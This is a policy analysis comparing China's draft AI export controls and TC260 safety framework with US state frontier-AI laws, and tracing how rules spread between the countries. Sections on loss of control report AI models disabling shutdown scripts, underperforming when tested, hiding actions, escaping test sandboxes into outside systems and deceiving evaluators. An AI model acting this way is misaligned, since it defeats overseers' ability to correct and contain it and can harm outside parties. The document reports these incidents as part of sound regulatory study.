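- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The first condition uses the same figure as the American state laws, far above the compute used for DeepSeek's R1. The second condition is easier to meet, because many large models activate only a small part of themselves at a time. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

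6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model would be restricted for its size, although it used only about an eighth of the compute threshold. 荣 lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but would meet the third condition, because 荣 counts it among the top ten.

A company can't plan for the third condition in the same way, because its rank depends on what its rivals release and on who measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have met the condition on the Artificial Analysis index before the index's October revision, but at the start of December no Chinese model met it on the revised version.

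According to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the draft considers training data as well as ability, and would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on its "important data", whatever their size. Chinese law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the backbone of the economy or other major public interests. Important data is data that could endanger security or the economy if it leaked.

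The draft also has detailed thresholds for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Existing rules on generated content fit agents badly, because an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable. 荣 reports that an agent technology would be restricted if it met any one of these standards:

| Ability | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a job into 20 or more steps with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the steps |
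| Teamwork | Coordinates 60 or more agents at once, takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, and gets consistent results at least 85% of the time |
| Using tools | Works with 200 or more outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

A company could not export at all an agent that reached such a level and was built mainly for national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. These rules limit transfers of the technology abroad, so a company could still build a more capable agent and sell its services in China.

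Two of the proposed entries are close to the usual idea of a frontier risk. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. In the ministry's published answers to reporters (2026), a spokesperson said that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack sensitive systems and would endanger "humanity's common security" if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained it, and that the controls were meant to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) puts more weight on competition, describing the draft as a way to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital in its rivalry with Washington. The entries on malicious code fit the safety explanation, but the size and rank conditions fit the competitive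 one better because they select China's most valuable models regardless of what harm those models could do.

### Internet access and open-weight releases

The draft would not restrict the most common way of selling AI abroad. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the state news agency's report on the ministry's explanation, says that access through an app, a website or another company's software would fall outside the controls, even for a restricted model. A small version that runs on a customer's own device would also be exempt. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A user in Brazil who queries a model in Beijing receives only the answer, so the technology itself stays in China.

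Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would be an export, because the weights would have to leave the country. The exporter would need a licence. Under China's general rules on technology exports, the company first asks the authorities for permission in principle, which can take 30 working days. It can hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract only after it has that permission. The licence itself can then take another 15 working days.

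Companies that publish their weights would avoid most of this. The draft would not apply to technology that is already public, so the published versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be unaffected. For future open releases, the ministry promises an automatic licence that would let companies export almost as soon as they report. This licence could also apply when a company installs a model on its own cloud abroad.

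These are surprising priorities for a safety rule. A company could wait months for permission to sell a restricted model to a single foreign bank, even under a contract with security conditions, but it could give the same model to everyone in the world, including that bank, almost immediately. The rule makes more sense if the government wants to spread Chinese AI and stop foreign buyers from acquiring exclusive technology.

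The draft would still require a licence, however, and a ministry could later make approval less automatic. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column published a week after the draft, argues that Beijing isn't shutting off the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. In August, Webster had judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control, and the draft leaves both options open.

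### The registration duty

The limits are only proposals, but Announcement No. 48 also created a duty that took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with 商务部 before exporting any of the listed technologies. This applies when:

- the company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- it licenses the technology for use abroad;
- the owner of the technology, or whoever ultimately controls it, becomes a foreign entity;
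- the ministry issues a notice requiring registration in some other case.

The third case closes a gap that the AI company Manus exposed. According to 荣, Manus developed an agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. Under the new rule, a company must register before such a change of control.

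Registration doesn't require approval. The company gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The ministry doesn't ask for safety tests, so it doesn't learn how dangerous the model is. According to 玉渊谭天, by 23 October, one week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. If that is right, registering delayed them very little. It also suggests that the ministry counts an open release as licensing technology for use abroad.

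The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries had already consulted leading companies, and two lawyers who took part told 玉渊谭天 that officials had adjusted several of the AI thresholds as the technology advanced. The companies now mainly ask for clearer instructions on how the rules will work.

To compare these rules with the American ones, suppose the company in the earlier example were based in Beijing and trained the same model, using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would face the following requirements:

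| What the company does | Rules in force | If the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Possibly an ethics review | No change |
| Uses it only inside the company | No filing | No change |
| Offers it to the public in China | Algorithm registration, security assessment and filing, content labels | No change |
| Sells access abroad over the internet | No export registration | No licence |
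| Publishes the weights | Export registration | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export registration | Full export licence |

The company's duties in California would begin with training, but in Beijing it would have no duties to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) until it wanted to offer the model to the Chinese public.

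## Frontier risks in China's safety framework and in US state laws

China's fullest official list of frontier risks is in its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee behind the filing tests, has published three versions, one each September since 2024. Several of the dangers the framework describes also appear in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, sometimes in nearly the same words. Large developers can be fined for ignoring the state laws, but the framework creates no legal duties.

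### Who writes the framework

TC260 drafted version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments of version 2.0. The state press sometimes makes the framework sound like a regulation by crediting it to "the Chinese government", as Lin (2025) did in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*.

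Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes version 1.0 of China's framework as a governance "toolbox" and not a new hard law. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng similarly called version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

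TC260 sorts the risks into three groups: flaws in models, data and hardware; misuse and accidents in applications; and wider effects on society, which include AI escaping human control. It then recommends technical countermeasures and gives advice to officials and companies. The list also includes risks far from the frontier, such as false answers, biased training data and robots that injure people. One of the supply-chain risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is American policy, described as certain countries using technology monopolies and export controls to cut off chips and software. The framework also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority of safety governance.

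### Changes across the three versions

In version 1.0 of its framework, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces in English, TC260 already warned that AI could help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 added in version 2.0 that models absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training, and that extremists could get at it through AI systems that look up documents. Sheehan and Singer report that one proposed remedy was to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training set. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for research into common rules for "catastrophic risks" from AI. Four days before its release, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the Chinese regulator had flagged dangers from combining AI with biology.

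In version 3.0, TC260 gave cyberattacks much more space and their own section. It says that people with little skill can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks fall behind. It also says that agents may start attacks nobody ordered, because breaking into a system helps them finish a legitimate task.

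TC260's account of loss of control has become less speculative. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compares the first two versions of its safety framework. In 2024, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025, it added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a governance principle.

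Version 3.0 keeps that principle and adds reports of what models have already done. Some disabled their shutdown scripts. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems outside it. The last description fits the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, though TC260 names no company. The preface also says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its progress will outpace their ability to predict and control it.

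TC260 first gave open-weight models serious attention in version 2.0. It warned that a flaw in a published model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". It proposed only to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that its developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Most leading closed models are American, so criticising both kinds also suits Chinese companies.

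Agents are the main addition in 2026. TC260 lists four kinds of problem: stolen identities and excessive permissions, misunderstood or hijacked goals, poisoned tools, and corrupted memories. A separate appendix explains how to manage these risks.

### The framework and three state laws

The American laws cover a few very large harms and attach duties to them. The Chinese framework covers many more harms and attaches none:

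| | AI Safety Governance Framework (China) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier risks named** | Weapons misuse (versions 1.0 and 2.0), cyberattacks, loss of control | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | As in California | As in California |
| **What triggers a duty** | Nothing | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
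| **Testing before release** | Recommended | As the company's own safety framework provides | As in California | As in California |
| **Internal use** | Advice on safe development | Confidential summaries of risk assessments to the state | As in California | As in California |
| **Publication** | None required | Safety framework and transparency report | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
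| **Incident reporting** | None required | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None | None | None |
| **Largest penalty for safety breaches** | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York |

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers few models. CSIS notes that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Developers often keep their compute secret, so the true number may well be higher. TC260's advice applies to models of any size, but such a broad scope is easy to set when developers face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

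Risks with the same name can differ in scope. The first cyber problem in version 3.0 covers a hacker who uses AI to write malware and directs each step of an attack. California counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so its definition would exclude this attack however much damage it did. An agent that attacked a power grid on its own initiative would fit both texts, provided the foreseeable harm was large enough to meet California's threshold.

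None of these four documents lets an official block a release. China's filing rules do, for services open to the Chinese public, but the filing tests don't cover the frontier risks, which China lists in a separate document. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) nevertheless presents China as already equipped for a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos.

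### Two provisions on loss of control

Neither TC260 nor California's legislature gives "loss of control" a precise general definition. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term (失控). The centre distinguishes two senses: a machine stops following its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that ignores its content filter is out of control in the first sense, while a model that prevents its developer from switching it off is out of control in both.

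Chinese officials use "loss of control" even more widely. In version 2.0, TC260 wrote of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that the knowledge could reach the wrong people. May 2026 guidelines on agents list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. A count of the phrase in Chinese policy would therefore combine at least three different concerns.

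The closest thing to a definition in version 3.0 is an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. The entry does not require that the behaviour hurt anyone.

California approaches the subject through harm. A model's escape from control counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm on the very large scale that the statute sets. The duty to report is separate, and covers loss of control that causes death or injury and certain kinds of deception even if nobody is hurt. Four cases show how differently the two provisions work:

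| What the model does | Does it fit TC260's description? | Must the company report it under TC260's framework? | Must the company report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly disables its shutdown script; nobody is hurt | Yes | No | No |
| Deliberately does badly in a test designed to provoke deception | Yes | No | No |
| Breaks out of a test and enters another company's computers, without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone | Yes | No | No |
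| Deceives its developer during normal use to avoid monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes, within 15 days |

TC260's description covers all four cases but doesn't require a report in any of them. California's law requires a report only in the fourth. The Chinese text is therefore the better list of warning signs, while California's law is more useful for getting a warning to the government. Other laws, such as hacking laws, could still apply to the third case in either country. That case is plausible. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute a month after the Hugging Face intrusion.

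California also requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight, and to follow that framework. The corresponding Chinese passages are recommendations. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 advised human control at critical stages of an AI system, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

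China's framework goes further than the state laws on shutdown because it advises companies to include a circuit breaker, though a company that leaves one out breaks no rule in the framework. CSIS found no equivalent of the vetoed SB 1047's shutdown requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. American companies don't have to promise a circuit breaker, but California can fine a company that promises one and breaks that promise.

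### The CSIS comparison

CSIS published its comparison of frontier AI rules in August 2026, covering developments through June. Its researchers, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, examined nine documents of very different standing:

| Type | Documents |
|---|---|
| Enacted state laws | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 |
| Vetoed state bill | California's SB 1047 |
| Pending state bills | Michigan's H.B. 4668, Massachusetts's S. 2630 |
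| Voluntary code that supports a binding law | The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| Company pledges | The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 |
| A company's proposal to lawmakers | Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework |

Four measures appeared repeatedly: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models, and take steps to reduce those risks. Caroli and Mehta call these an "emerging global baseline". They found much less agreement on which models and harms to cover. For example, the EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American one, and the EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Requirements for outside evaluation were contentious, and a duty to withhold a model that is too dangerous lacked general support.

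None of the nine is a Chinese law or government framework. The only Chinese connection is that Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments. The study is therefore good evidence that American states, the EU and the companies both regulate are converging, but no evidence that China has joined them.

On paper, China has two of the four measures. No Chinese rule requires a developer to write its own framework for frontier risks or to publish one, but providers must assess and reduce risks before offering a service to the public. However, those assessments use TC260's list of 31 risks, which is mostly about content, privacy and discrimination, whereas every American law in the study is about catastrophes.

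### Shared words and shared rules

The most common mistake in comparing the two countries is to treat shared vocabulary as shared rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) summarises version 3.0 as a document that "mandates" broad controls on content and data. The article's main points also include Chinese penalties against apps for breaking the labelling rules, and California's fines under SB 53. Version 3.0 is not law, but a reader who saw it listed between the labelling rules and SB 53, which are, would reasonably assume that it was.

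"Safety framework" is the most confusing of the shared terms. In California it means a document that a company writes about its own practices and must follow, while in China it means a nonbinding document that a government committee writes for everyone. We therefore learn almost nothing about what a developer in either place can do without penalty from the fact that both countries have safety frameworks for frontier AI.

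The mistake can also make American law look weaker than it is. Under SB 53, a company that builds an agent on a model above the compute threshold has the same duties as any other frontier developer, even though the law has no special rules for agents.

The similar vocabulary has some value for implicit coordination, which needs a limit that both governments recognise. Chinese and American officials now describe deceptive or uncontrollable models in terms that both would understand, but so far they share only that description.

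### Whether the framework leads to binding rules

China often starts with guidance and makes it binding later, so the framework may indicate what Chinese law will require in a year or two. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of the planned standards, on labelling AI content, were in force.

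The later record is less encouraging for frontier risks:

| Later document | Timing | Does it bind companies? | What it does about frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard for the filing tests | Published April 2025, seven months after version 1.0 | In practice | Adds no required test for them |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025, a year after version 1.0 | Yes | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | Passed October 2025, six weeks after version 2.0 | It gives developers no specific AI duty | Promises better risk monitoring and assessment |
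| Policy on agents | Issued May 2026, eight months after version 2.0 | Mostly guidance | Asks developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| Draft export catalogue | Published October 2026, a month after version 3.0 | Only if adopted | Would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code |

Labelling is the clearest success, but it is weak evidence that the framework had any effect. Chinese rules from January 2023 already required labels on some synthetic content. The CAC published a draft of the newer labelling rules five days after version 1.0 of the framework, so officials must have been preparing both at the same time.

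The filing tests are a better check on the theory, because TC260 was responsible for both the safety framework and the filing standard. It named weapons misuse and loss of control as risks in the framework in September 2024. When it turned its filing requirements into a national standard the following spring, it could have required tests for those risks but didn't.

Agents fit the theory only loosely, because the ministries acted first and TC260 filled in the detail later. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that the CAC, the state planning body and MIIT jointly issued the May 2026 policy. Four months later, TC260 gave agents their own section and appendix in version 3.0 of its framework. TC260 has also followed guidance with more guidance. In January 2026 its secretariat circulated a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI, a type of document that explains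 standards and is not binding.

China's slow progress on frontier risks may be partly due to a lack of testing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the country still needs regular specialist tests for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. A colleague from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that would combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If a binding rule ever put this system into effect, China would require more than California does.

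TC260 has at least begun work on risk grading. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading risks by an AI system's intelligence, its uses and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Such a standard could let a regulator impose strict tests on only the most capable models. Chinese rules on public services don't yet make that distinction. In version 3.0, a year later, grading was still a set of principles in an appendix.

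Open-weight models could be the next subject on which China turns guidance into law. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports policy analysts' view that regulation might change soon, now that models like GLM-5.2 are so near the frontier. The export draft that followed in October would instead grant open releases a licence automatically. China's record of turning guidance into law is strongest on matters the CAC already policed, such as labelling. It has not yet required models to pass a test for any of the framework's frontier risks before release.

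## Why some of the rules resemble each other

Where American and Chinese AI rules are similar, one side may have borrowed from the other, or both may have reacted separately to the same technology and the same scandals. Borrowing would at least mean that people in one country study the other's rules, which a government must do before it can respond to them. Separate reactions could produce similar rules without either country studying the other's.

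### How policies spread between governments

In policy diffusion, one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in "The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion" (2008), tracked the spread of smoking restrictions among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, competed with their neighbours for business, imitated larger cities and gave way to pressure from state governments. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett used nearly the same four mechanisms in "The International Diffusion of Liberalism" (2006) to explain why so many countries turned to free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century.

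Learning and imitation are easy to confuse. According to Shipan and Volden, a government that learns focuses on the policy and its results, while one that imitates focuses on the other government and wants to look like it. A regulator learning from California's SB 53 would wait to see whether it prevented any harm, but one imitating California could copy the law the day it passed. Shipan and Volden found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the effects of the other mechanisms.

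| Explanation | Why the second government acts | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The policy worked elsewhere | Drafters discuss results and leave out what failed |
| Competition | It fears losing business or power to the first | Officials or companies point to the rival's rule |
| Imitation (copying) | It wants to resemble the first, or be accepted by it | Borrowed names and wording, little interest in results |
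| Coercion | A stronger government makes it | A threat, or a condition attached to money or trade |
| Common cause | Both face the same problem | Similar aims and timing, different details |

The last explanation is related to Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies, treating each society as separate evidence. Francis Galton asked how many of the customs were independent, since peoples might have copied them from each other or inherited them from a common source. Policy researchers have the opposite worry, that what looks like copying may be independent. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that people on a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying each other.

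### Telling copying from a common cause

The order of adoption can show that an earlier rule wasn't copied from a later one, but it can't prove that the later rule was copied, because one country would usually act first even if both were responding independently to the same problem.

Shared details, especially arbitrary ones, are better evidence of copying than shared general requirements, such as testing models, which any sensible drafter would include. For example, California and New York both begin most duties at $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold few drafters would choose independently. New York's law also repeats much of California's wording, so its drafters undoubtedly copied from California's law.

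The most direct evidence of borrowing would be a drafter's citation, but officials in both countries have reasons to leave it out. An American legislator would win few votes by crediting the Cyberspace Administration of China. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Chinese authorities often launch a domestic project in "Party-speak" shortly before joining an international one, because an idea needs Chinese roots to last. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The lack of a citation is therefore weak evidence that no borrowing took place. Shared advisers can show how an idea could have travelled between the two countries, but not that it did.

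### The path of the 10²⁶ figure

Several American AI rules share a compute threshold because American governments routinely copy from one another. President Biden's order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and no known model had reached it at the time. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047 in 2024 and again in SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed.

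US export controls are another, more direct link to China. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that used the same figure to decide when a company would need a licence to send a model's weights abroad, though it exempted published weights. Caixin Global's *Detailed explanation of new US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reported at the time that companies outside the United States that used Nvidia's chips to develop advanced models would need American permission to export the weights to certain countries, including China. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

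Like the abandoned American export rule, China's draft of October 2026 would apply the figure to exporting a model and would exempt technology that is already public. It is therefore much closer to that rule than to the state laws, which use the figure to determine who must disclose their safety work.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the matching number suggests copying. Suppose that copying and independent choice seemed equally likely before anyone compared the figures. A drafter working independently might reasonably have chosen 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, and so had about one chance in four of matching the American figure. A drafter who copied would certainly match it, so the odds of copying are four to one. If the drafters wanted to catch only the largest models, they may have been choosing between 10²⁵ (the European Union's threshold) and 10²⁶, in which case the odds fall to two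 to one. A match on an irregular number such as 3.7 × 10²⁵ would have been close to proof of copying.

Other parts of the draft give mixed evidence of borrowing from American rules. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026), which goes through the annex item by item, reports that the draft would restrict designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below. The number labels a generation of chip-making, and the American chip controls of October 2022 set their threshold for advanced processors at 16 or 14 nanometres. But the draft's detailed thresholds for AI agents have no counterpart in American rules, so the drafters could set numbers without a foreign rule to copy.

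Chinese officials monitor American export rules. On 22 June, ten days after Washington banned foreign use of two American AI models, Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) listed the ban in its weekly trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*. The 6 July issue listed the withdrawal of the order on Anthropic's models. Record China's *Countering the U.S., Chinese Think Tank Publishes List of 63 Export-Controlled Technologies* (2026) repeats a Hong Kong report that a Chinese research team had used the American export control system as a reference for its own proposed list. That list was unofficial, and the reported examples were rare earths and quantum communication, not AI models.

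Beijing's reasons for controlling model exports at all are less clear. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) dates the first report of talks between Chinese officials and companies to 7 July, less than four weeks after the American ban. That timing would fit competition as a motive. But AsiaOne reports that Beijing had worried about the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos, which had also alarmed Washington. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) give a third reason, that China used to depend on imported technology and now has some of its own to protect.

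Chinese drafters probably copied the figure from the United States. It is unclear whether copying also explains the decision to control exports. Even if the drafters did copy the figure, the two countries would not share a limit on dangerous models, because neither uses it to restrict what a company may train.

### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese version

The companies' promises resemble each other more closely. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. The signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but only one Chinese developer, Z.ai. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

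Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). An industry alliance guided by MIIT, the industry ministry, led the effort, and a think tank under the ministry announced it. The main promises compare as follows:

| Promise | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one's own models to find severe threats ("red-teaming") | Yes | Yes |
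| Disclose what models can and can't do | Yes | Yes |
| Make part of the organisation responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Support research on the risks of large models | Yes | Yes |
| Use frontier models to help solve global problems | Yes | Yes |
| Set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable | Yes | No equivalent |
| Hold a model back if its risks can't be kept below them | Yes | No equivalent |
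| Secure data and critical infrastructure | Mainly cybersecurity for unreleased weights | More comprehensive |
| Take safety measures for open-source projects | No specific promise | Yes |

Singer finds that some of the wording is identical and concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The promise to help solve global problems is particularly good evidence, because a safety pledge doesn't need to include it. A similar promise appeared earlier in the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven American companies in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models with red teams, report the models' limits and use AI on society's greatest challenges. The Seoul text repeated these promises, and the Chinese text later included versions of them.

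The Chinese companies copied the Seoul commitments, with some changes. They could hardly have learned from the results, because the Seoul signatories weren't due to publish their safety frameworks until the Paris summit in February 2025. The Chinese companies added promises on open-source software, an area where they are especially competitive, and left out the thresholds, which were the centre of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

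A copied promise might still lead to regulation. In 2019 and 2020, the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge that, according to Singer, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But regulators can only turn what is in a pledge into law, and the copied promise does not set a point at which a company must stop.

### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

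The China AI Safety and Development Association is the case with the best record of who spread the idea. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which Chinese officials and scientists attended. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces what happened next, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

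They describe four people as especially important, all of whom already had ties to foreign experts:

- **Andrew Yao**, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and the only winner of the Turing Award in China, helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings.
- **Xue Lan**, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and signed two of the first three statements from those dialogues.
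- **Fu Ying**, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has held long-standing talks with American think tanks.
- **Zeng Yi**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit led to.

At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded to remarks by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, by welcoming the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership included an AI safety supervision system in its five-year plans for the economy and society. Some in the field took this as encouragement, though the text did not promise an institute or mention frontier risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent the Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United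 Nations that mentioned a Chinese network roughly equivalent to an institute.

The founders finally presented the association in Paris in February 2025, and Fu publicly described it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. A launch document listed evaluation, research and standard setting as the work of such bodies abroad, which largely matches the three functions of the original British institute. The founders instead took the structure from Canada, France and India, which had all given the job to a network of existing organisations. A network also spared the Chinese government from choosing between rival groups.

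The founders did not give the association itself a testing role, the part of the British and American model that would have affected Chinese developers most. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at the association, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

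Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s, and a 2021 document on AI ethics, from a body that Xue chaired under the science ministry, called for AI to remain under human control at all times, so the concern was not imported. The institution did depend on foreign examples, because a Chinese body could not have called itself a counterpart to safety institutes before those institutes existed. The resemblance is best explained as learning by the experts, who took the foreign institutes' arguments and methods seriously, and copying by the state, which accepted the label without the testing.

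### Rules on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI service designed to act as a friend or partner. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. The CAC published the first draft of its own rules about eleven weeks later, in December. That draft is the best place to look for foreign influence because companies and the public had not yet commented on it.

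| | California's SB 243 | The CAC's draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to AI | Whenever a reasonable person might be misled | Always |
| Reminders to take a break | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| A user who talks of suicide | The service refers the user to a crisis line | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
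| Children | Measures against sexual images | A guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Political content | Nothing | Must follow core socialist values |
| Official oversight | Annual reports from July 2027 | Security assessments for large services |

Chinese drafters had time to copy from California, but few of the details match. The interval between reminders is a useful check because it is arbitrary, so a match would suggest copying. California chose three hours, as New York's earlier law on AI companions had, while the CAC chose two. The CAC also had Chinese precedents for limiting screen time, since in 2019 the government had restricted how long children could play online games, and in 2021 it tightened the limits.

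Both governments were responding to the same fear. Families in the United States had sued chatbot companies after teenagers who confided in chatbots killed themselves, and the deaths drew worldwide attention. The Chinese standards committee TC260 warned about emotional dependence on humanlike AI in September 2025, before California's bill became law. If the American deaths influenced Chinese officials, the officials were learning from the deaths themselves rather than from California's law.

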